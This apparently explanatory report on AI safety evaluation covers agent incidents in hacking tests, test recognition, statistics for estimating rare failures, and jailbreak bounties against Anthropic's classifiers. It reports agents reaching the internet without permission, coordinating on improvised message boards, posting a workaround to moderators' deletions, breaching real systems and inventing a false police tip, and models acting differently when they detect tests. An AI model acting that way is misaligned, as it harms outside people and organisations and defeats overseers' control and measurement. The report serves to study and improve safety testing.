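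OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The agents overloaded the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out within two days.

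The tests measured whether the models could hack, but not whether they would attack someone outside the exercise to get an answer. OpenAI created an evaluation of that tendency only after the breach, and found that it could fall by a factor of more than 100 when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An automated review system that OpenAI uses in its products would also have flagged many of the agents' actions.

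This is reasonable evidence that ordinary customers faced a much smaller risk. It also shows how much a result can depend on the deployment setting, since a test of the finished product might never have revealed the behaviour. The hundredfold reduction applies to a type of failure that OpenAI already knew about when it designed the evaluation, so it can't show how often the same safeguards would stop a different type.

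### Other failures without an attacker

An earlier break-in took longer to become known. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, twelve weeks later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model had opened non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

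Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found another case, in which OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a German wiki. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI had not yet built the evaluation that it created after the Hugging Face breach. That evaluation also measured attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym, which is much narrower than testing whether an agent will respect the limits of any website it visits.

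Anthropic found its own incidents mainly by searching old logs. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. As in OpenAI's tests, the evaluators wanted to measure hacking ability, so the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

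A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had released the model in February without knowing about the incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further case of similar severity. This is much better evidence than the first search, but it still depends on the filter and on one Claude model's judgement of another.

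In a separate case, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skill and found a different failure in the transcripts. It had given the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

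These cases all came from hacking tests. Anthropic argued in September that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The following month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder failures, some on US government websites. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to get data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

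On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police page, inventing an account of seeing a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms in general. The person who wrote the instructions anticipated several kinds of harm but missed this one, and someone writing a test set could make the same mistake.

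Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it did not mislead an investigation, but the police called the delay unacceptable. The case is minor compared with the Hugging Face breach, but it is harder to explain as a side effect of hacking tests because the task was routine.

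In these incidents, labs and outsiders learned of failures through a victim's announcement, security alerts, log searches and a government test designed for another purpose. Red-teaming for misuse would probably not have found most of them, because it starts with a person asking for something harmful. Monitoring what agents do can catch failures that nobody thought to test for, though in several of these cases it caught them only after the damage was done.

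### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that covers the right situation can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. In their reasoning before acting, recent frontier models quite often write that a situation looks artificial or may be an evaluation. The frequency varies widely by model and scenario. A model may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so counting these comments gives only a rough idea of the problem.

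A simple calculation shows the effect. Let r be the share of test runs that the model recognises as tests, f₁ its failure rate in those runs, and f₂ its failure rate when it takes the situation to be real. The test measures an average of the two rates:

measured failure rate = r × f₁ + (1 − r) × f₂

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs as tests and never fails in those, but fails in 5% of other runs. The measured failure rate will be 1%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate after release will be 5%. A million more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

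Tests can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that takes its target for a practice system might attack it more freely than it would attack a real one. In the four incidents from Anthropic's September report, Claude's instructions wrongly described the targets as practice systems. To see how much this mattered, Anthropic altered one transcript so that the setting looked more real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. One altered transcript is limited evidence, but it suggests that a mistaken belief about the setting does not fully explain the behaviour.

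For a worst-case claim, the set S has to include situations that the model takes to be real, and testers cannot be sure that the model takes any of their tests to be real. More realistic tests would help, and live websites are about as realistic as a test can get. But access to live websites also let a model send a false murder tip to the police during a routine exercise. After that incident, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, and UK AISI no longer provides it by default in hacking tests. Both changes protect outsiders, but they may also make tests easier for a model to recognise.

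## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Serious failures can be so rare that a lab's tests find none. Engineers and statisticians worked out decades ago how little it proves when tests find no failures. Since 2024, researchers have looked for ways to learn more from the same number of tests, for instance by measuring how close a model came to failing. These methods can support a claim about how often a model fails, but they are much less useful for estimating the risk from an attacker, who does not pick requests at random.

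### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a lab runs n independent tests. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the lab would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

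| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 100 million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

A product that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail up to 30,000 times a day if it is used 100 million times daily. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 tests are too few to show that. The lab would need 300 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day, which equals three days of the product's traffic.

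Labs do report zero failures in tests. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a share of 0.0% and no attempts by the model to get around an automated reviewer, and object that "zero is not a rate". They also cite a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that model could still misgrade as often as about one run in 930.

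Red-teaming usually doesn't meet the conditions for the rule of three. The tests have to be independent, so Kaur's expert, who adapts each probe to the last reply, has run only one trial. The mix of tests also has to match real use, and whoever scores the replies has to catch every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Aviation faced this problem long before AI did. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 342 years.

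In 1993, two papers examined whether engineers could avoid all this testing. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered reliability growth models, which predict a program's reliability from its record of failures as programmers repair it. The paper concluded that these models still required far too much testing.

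They were also sceptical of redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of the same program. If each of three versions fails once in a thousand hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But programmers on different teams may make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

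The same problem arises when a lab stacks safeguards. If a model refuses 99.9% of forbidden requests and a filter catches 99.9% of them, multiplying the two failure rates gives an estimate that one in a million gets through. That estimate holds only if requests that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter. An attacker will look for requests that get past both, and Nasr and colleagues got past several filters used together.

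The other 1993 paper, by Littlewood and Strigini, covered a wider range of evidence, including long testing of a finished program, models of how its parts fit together and informal appeals to good engineering practice. They found that each kind could support only a limited claim, and that combining them would support a stronger one but still not meet the billion-hour requirement. They concluded that nobody could validate complex software to that level at the time and that engineers had to take this into account. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise called the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

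AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can search an enormous number of records. After its incidents in 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. If a search of that size found no failures, and the judge missed none, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about six in a billion. But developers can collect records of real use only after the model is in a position to do damage.

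### The chance that the next failure is a new kind

When testing does find failures, how often each kind recurs gives some information about the kinds not yet found. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate what remains while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure found will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures found.

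Suppose the pharmacy chain collects 40 reports of its chatbot giving a dose. Eighteen concern painkillers, eleven sleeping pills and six antibiotics. The other five each concern a type of drug that appears in no other report. The estimated chance that the next report will involve a type of drug not yet reported is therefore 5/40, or one in eight.

This works because a report removed at random from the 40 can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its kind is missing from the remaining 39 only if it is one of the five whose kind appeared once. The share of such reports, 5 in 40, therefore approximates the chance that the next report will be of a new kind.

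The estimate is easy to calculate and useful for deciding whether to continue a campaign. If a third of the findings are still one of a kind, stopping would be premature. A low figure, however, is much weaker evidence that testers have found everything. It depends on how finely the reports are sorted, ignores severity, and applies only to the next finding by testers who carry on as before. One of OpenAI's automated attackers in 2024 succeeded 96% of the time with almost identical attacks. If its findings were sorted by method, hardly any would be one of a kind, and the estimate would be low even though much remained to discover.

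### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether a reply was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured each query's "elicitation probability", which is how likely it is to produce a harmful reply, even if it has not yet done so. Two queries that are both refused look the same in an ordinary test, but one might get a harmful reply once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion.

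Their forecast takes five steps:

1. Collect test queries, typically 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will face after release.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability p. This can mean sampling many replies. If the target is one fixed sentence, the probabilities that the model assigns to its words give the answer in a single pass.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
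4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. Fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. For 100,000 queries, read off the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century. For a wide range of quantities, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail forms a straight line on this kind of plot. They support that choice with an analogy to how language models improve with training and with the fit to their data, but they don't prove it.

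Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. A straight line through those two points gives the following forecast.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability they reach | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
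| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

As powers of ten, the probabilities have exponents of −6, −4, −2.67 and −1.78, so each tenfold increase in queries brings the exponent a third closer to zero. If the lab had sampled one reply to each of its 1,000 queries, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. The forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

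### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used small samples of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

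The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to just over 20 with 1,000. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

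Across all the settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually informative but occasionally fails badly, and a lab would not know in advance which forecasts would fail. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method produced them only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

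The researchers also forecast how many queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability. Their average error was about a factor of six, while the simpler method was off by a factor of several thousand. Their third forecast was the chance that at least one query in a deployment would produce the target sentence. That chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce it, because many small probabilities add up.

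In a separate experiment without attackers, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model. They forecast how strongly the worst of these would push Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards multiple-choice answers such as resisting shutdown. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does when it acts freely.

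All these deployments were small by commercial standards. The largest forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running that many. Jones and colleagues think the trend could hold for larger deployments, and it may well, but nobody has shown that it does.

### When the line is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to prompts written by real people. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven. In one case, which they chose for its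 large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues had mostly seen errors in the other direction. Their queries for each substance came from one model following one instruction, so the test queries probably resembled the later ones closely. Queries from chatbot users vary much more.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into parts. One is noise from fitting the line to only a few points, which tends to push the forecast up when there are ten points. Another arises when the true tail curves instead of following a line, and it can push the forecast either way. A third always pushes the forecast down, and it arises when deployment contains a rare kind of input that happened not to occur in the test. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, while the highest scores come from the rare ones.

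Tests can easily miss failures that will occur in deployment. For example, if one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a forbidden request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. Researchers can fit a line to scores on common prompts and extrapolate to rare ones, but a better way of fitting the line won't help if the scores carry no information about the rare prompts.

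Their remedy is to change the model so that its highest scores fall closer to the forecast line. They did this by fine-tuning small models, with at most eight billion parameters, and reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking a secret later in its reply, where the score does not measure it.

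### Searching for failures and weighting them

Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. Importance sampling runs more tests where failures are common, then adjusts the estimate to account for the extra tests. Suppose one customer message in a million mentions a certain rare drug, and a pharmacy's chatbot fails by giving a dose in half of those cases. A random sample of 10,000 messages would probably contain no mention of the drug. A tester could instead make half of the 10,000 test messages mention it and see about 2,500 failures. Such messages are 500,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimate is 2,500 ÷ 500,000 ÷ 10,000, or one failure in two million messages, which matches the true rate.

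*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that any red-teaming method can produce a rate estimate in this way if the tester can work out the weights. In practice, a red team that finds a jailbreak rarely knows how often ordinary users would type it, and without that number the finding shows only that the failure is possible.

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, used very small language models of one, two and four layers so that they could check their estimates. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token when its input was a random string of a given type, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. They measured the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation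 method only 65,536 runs.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with a method that estimates a rare token's probability without searching for inputs that produce it. This method records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and assumes the parts vary independently. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones, some of which may fall in the region that produces the rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling.

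Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because searching can fail completely. Their example is a program that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the chance that a random input will do so is easy to estimate, at about one in 2^256. If a dangerous model had a failure that well hidden, red-teaming would never find it, but someone who understood the model's internal workings might still be able to estimate its probability. Paul Christiano, whose hopes for adversarial training depended partly on tools for examining those workings, advised the project.

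Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark and found a problem with the comparison. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's raw estimates using the true probabilities, which a lab would not have. Without the adjustment, the searches often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of exactly zero. The method based on activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which also works on activations, was less biased, but its estimates varied more. They conclude that the best choice depends on whether overestimating or underestimating would do more harm. For catastrophic misuse, underestimating is clearly worse.

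### Larger models, one prompt at a time

Other work in 2026 studied complete replies from models that people use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open models the same 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge scored the replies, and the higher figures depend on it being very accurate, because with 10,000 replies per request, even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would flag most requests.

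To avoid sampling so many replies, Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make harmful replies more common and then weighted the results. Their estimates matched the brute-force ones with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

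*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated much rarer events, down to one in a billion, by adjusting the model's weights until the event became common. For events rarer than one in ten million on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth on average. Yang and colleagues also tested a competing method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). That method explores replies by changing them step by step, and it never reached events rarer than about one in 100,000.

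Safety training shifts a model's probabilities away from a failure. Reichherzer and colleagues pushed the probabilities in the opposite direction until the failure became common, measured the failure rate there, and extrapolated to the real model. One test asked Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand runs typically showed no failures, and measuring the rate directly took a few hundred thousand. The new method needed at most about 1,000 scored runs, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate.

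This is impressive progress, and it makes it harder to excuse a system card that reports only zero observed failures, since a lab could often estimate the failure rate instead. Most outside testers could not, because they can only type prompts, and these methods need the model's weights, activations or full token probabilities. The methods also require somebody to have already defined the failure, and they usually estimate its rate for one fixed prompt. OpenAI had no evaluation for the kind of behaviour its models showed when they broke into Hugging Face, so beforehand it had no defined failure whose rate it could estimate.

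### Replaying real conversations

For more common failures, a lab can bring testing closer to real use by taking past conversations with an older model and having the new one write the replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) propose this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They argue that ordinary evaluations are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave, because the evaluations cover too little, they do not resemble real use, and models can generally recognise them as tests.

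OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a trial with GPT-5.4. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Difficult prompts are evidently a poor way to predict how common failures will be, although they are good for finding them.

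Outsiders may be able to estimate a lab's failure rates without access to its private conversations. OpenAI ran its models on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and compared the resulting failure rates with those in its own products. The failures ranged in frequency over four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. A predicted rate of one in 10,000 could therefore correspond to an actual rate between about one in 900 and one in 110,000. These estimates are imprecise but good enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

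These results are consistent with Schwarzer and Niekum's failed forecasts on WildChat. OpenAI predicted how often failures occur across all conversations, while Schwarzer and Niekum tried to predict the single most dangerous prompt. Averages carry over from one large group of users to another much better than extremes do. The rule of three also applies to replayed conversations. A failure that happens once in a hundred million conversations will almost certainly not appear in a replay of one million.

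### When users stop resembling the sample

All of these estimates depend on a probability distribution over inputs, even if that distribution puts all its weight on a single prompt. If D(x) is the share of uses that consist of input x, and p(x) is the chance that x makes the model fail, the overall failure rate is the sum of D(x) × p(x) over all inputs. A lab can measure this sum accurately and still be wrong about next month's failure rate, because users determine D and can change it while the model stays the same.

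Suppose a product has 100 million uses a day and fails once in every ten million, or about ten times a day. Someone then posts a jailbreak that works half the time. If a thousand people each try it ten times a day, they add 5,000 daily failures. The original estimate was correct for the original users, but the failure rate is now about 500 times higher, even though the new requests make up only 0.01% of traffic.

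A single attacker can have this effect. The forecasting method might show that one query in 100,000 works once in 60 attempts. An ordinary user who stumbles on that query will probably get a refusal and move on, while an attacker will send it again. A determined attacker also compares queries, keeps the promising ones and improves them. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only attackers who do not adapt. When Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences adaptively, most failed badly, though earlier test results had shown no sign of this.

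A new attack method can also break the fitted trend, because the line extrapolates from the ten highest scores of the methods already in the test. A new method is the kind of missing input that Schwarzer and Niekum describe. They prove that two sets of inputs can differ by an arbitrarily small amount on standard measures and still have very different extremes once the deployment is large enough. It is therefore not enough to check that test prompts resemble real ones on average.

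Innocent changes in use can have similar effects, such as when customers find new tasks for a model or businesses connect it to new tools. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, though they note that this does not account for changes over time. They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability after release, which could help a lab see whether the model is getting closer to a failure. The lab would have to keep updating this forecast, but it would at least be based on current users.

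### From a rate to a worst case

In principle, a rate estimate could support a worst-case claim. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution that gives every possible input a nonzero probability, then estimating the chance that an input drawn from it causes a catastrophe. If that chance were exactly zero, no possible input could cause one.

If all of the roughly 10^47 possible ten-token messages are equally likely, and exactly one of them always causes a catastrophe, the failure rate is one in 10^47. To rule that out by random sampling, a lab would need about 3 × 10^47 tests without a failure, more than it would take to try every message once. The rarest events in the experiments by Wu and Hilton and by Yang and colleagues had probabilities of about one in 10^9, which is 38 orders of magnitude higher. Closing that gap would take a mathematical understanding of the model, which nobody has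 for large language models.

Testing can support a claim about the failure rate under a stated distribution of inputs. For the pharmacy, a sound claim would read: "The chain took a random sample of 300,000 messages that customers sent in September and ran them through the current chatbot with its filter switched on. Reviewers who could recognise a dose found none in the replies. If October's messages arrive in the same mix, and the reviewers missed nothing, then with 95% confidence fewer than one message in 100,000 will get a reply containing a dose."

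The chain has to repeat the test if it updates the chatbot, changes the filter or starts serving different customers. Hardly anyone in the September sample was trying to break the chatbot, so the sample contains almost no information about how long a determined stranger would need to do it.

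## Measuring safeguards by the effort needed to break them, 2025 to 2026

Labs can estimate how long a determined outsider would need to break a safeguard by paying skilled outsiders to try and timing them. Safe makers do something similar: because any safe will open eventually, they rate each one by how many minutes it holds out against an expert with tools. Redwood Research timed attacks on its injury classifier in 2022, and by 2025 Anthropic and UK AISI were measuring the safeguards on leading models by the hours of skilled work needed to break them.

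Testers kept finding ways to break models' safeguards, so asking only whether it was possible had become uninformative. The effort required can still differ widely, since one system may fail after ten minutes of work and another after a week. This difference matters because many people who might want help with a weapon have limited skill, money and patience. A result measured in hours supports a bounded-attacker claim, namely that people with roughly the testers' skill and tools are unlikely to succeed in much less time. It gives no assurance about attackers who are more skilled, more numerous or more patient.

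### Anthropic's bug bounty

Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence with two classifiers. One screens the user's input, and the other screens the model's answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

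To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 participated actively. Over two months, they tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if an automated grader judged that it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on all ten.

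None of the 113 reports did. Nine succeeded on more than six questions. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. Under that standard, the best participant succeeded on six across several reports.

Anthropic's headline figure of over 3,000 hours comes from the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues measured how long each participant used the system and adjusted the totals to match a survey. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey.

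This was a serious test, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it. Participants got paid once they reached half the full detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. On the other hand, many of the best reports exploited the grader, for instance with very long answers, and Sharma and colleagues think those answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

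One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and so did not count the jailbreak. Excluding it is reasonable when judging the classifier alone, but a failure in any part of the system can help an attacker.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues partly address this objection with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. If partial answers were worthless, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

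That calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In their data, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. Someone who is missing two answers out of ten can also look for them in a library or try another jailbreak. Willison's objection therefore has some merit, although a universal jailbreak is clearly more dangerous.

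### The public demonstration

Anthropic also developed a more practical version, which increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. From 3 to 10 February 2025, it invited the public to try to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by its classifiers, answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it.

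Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case, because that participant had to feed the model parts of an answer. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic had announced the bug bounty result on the day the demonstration opened. Within a week, people testing a system of the same design had found a universal jailbreak after a similar amount of work. The two results are compatible, because a test of a few thousand hours can easily miss a jailbreak that people find about once every few thousand hours.

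Some conditions made the demonstration easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the defence. The one-week limit made the demonstration harder, since a real attacker would have more time.

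### The 2026 classifiers

The first design judged questions and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit that separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that evaluates each answer together with its question. In the final version, a low-compute check of the model's internal activations screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. This system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic over a month.

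Anthropic tested four systems by offering bounties of up to $35,000. It defined a high-risk weakness as an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First design | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
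| Questions and answers read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The 27-hour figure in the first row is how long successful attackers said they had worked. The thousands of hours in Anthropic's earlier announcements are totals for all participants, including those who found nothing. Someone deciding whether to attempt an attack would care about both, because the 27-hour figure leaves out the risk of working just as long and failing.

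Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk weakness took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four, but a single weakness is not much data. If the final version were no better than the first design, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been roughly 12%. If it were only as good as the two-stage version, that chance would have been nearly 50%. Anthropic also changed the payments and replaced four of the questions partway through the series. The final version is certainly the cheapest to run and may well be the most robust, but these tests are not enough to show that it is more robust than the others.

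The finding of no universal jailbreak also depends on a strict rule that an attack counts as universal only if it gets answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk weakness in the final version produced answers to at least six.

The result for the two-stage version depended on who tested it. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, using substantial effort and automated tools. The final version has had about a third as many bounty attempts, so the lack of a universal jailbreak in that version is weak evidence about what such experts could do. Anthropic acknowledged in its January 2026 summary that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

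Breaking safeguards takes time, and it can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it took a difficult science test. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. A novice who gets past the safeguards this way may receive worse advice without realising it. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

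### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's experts have attacked models from several labs, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The report also states that they needed 10 minutes to get one leading model to answer requests about biological misuse, and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

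The experts broke the first model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the second. The ten minutes therefore exclude the work of devising the public attack. Needing a new attack is still real progress, because people must do original work to break a defence that stops every known attack. However, the comparison covers only two models, which doesn't establish a trend, and one of the most heavily defended subjects.

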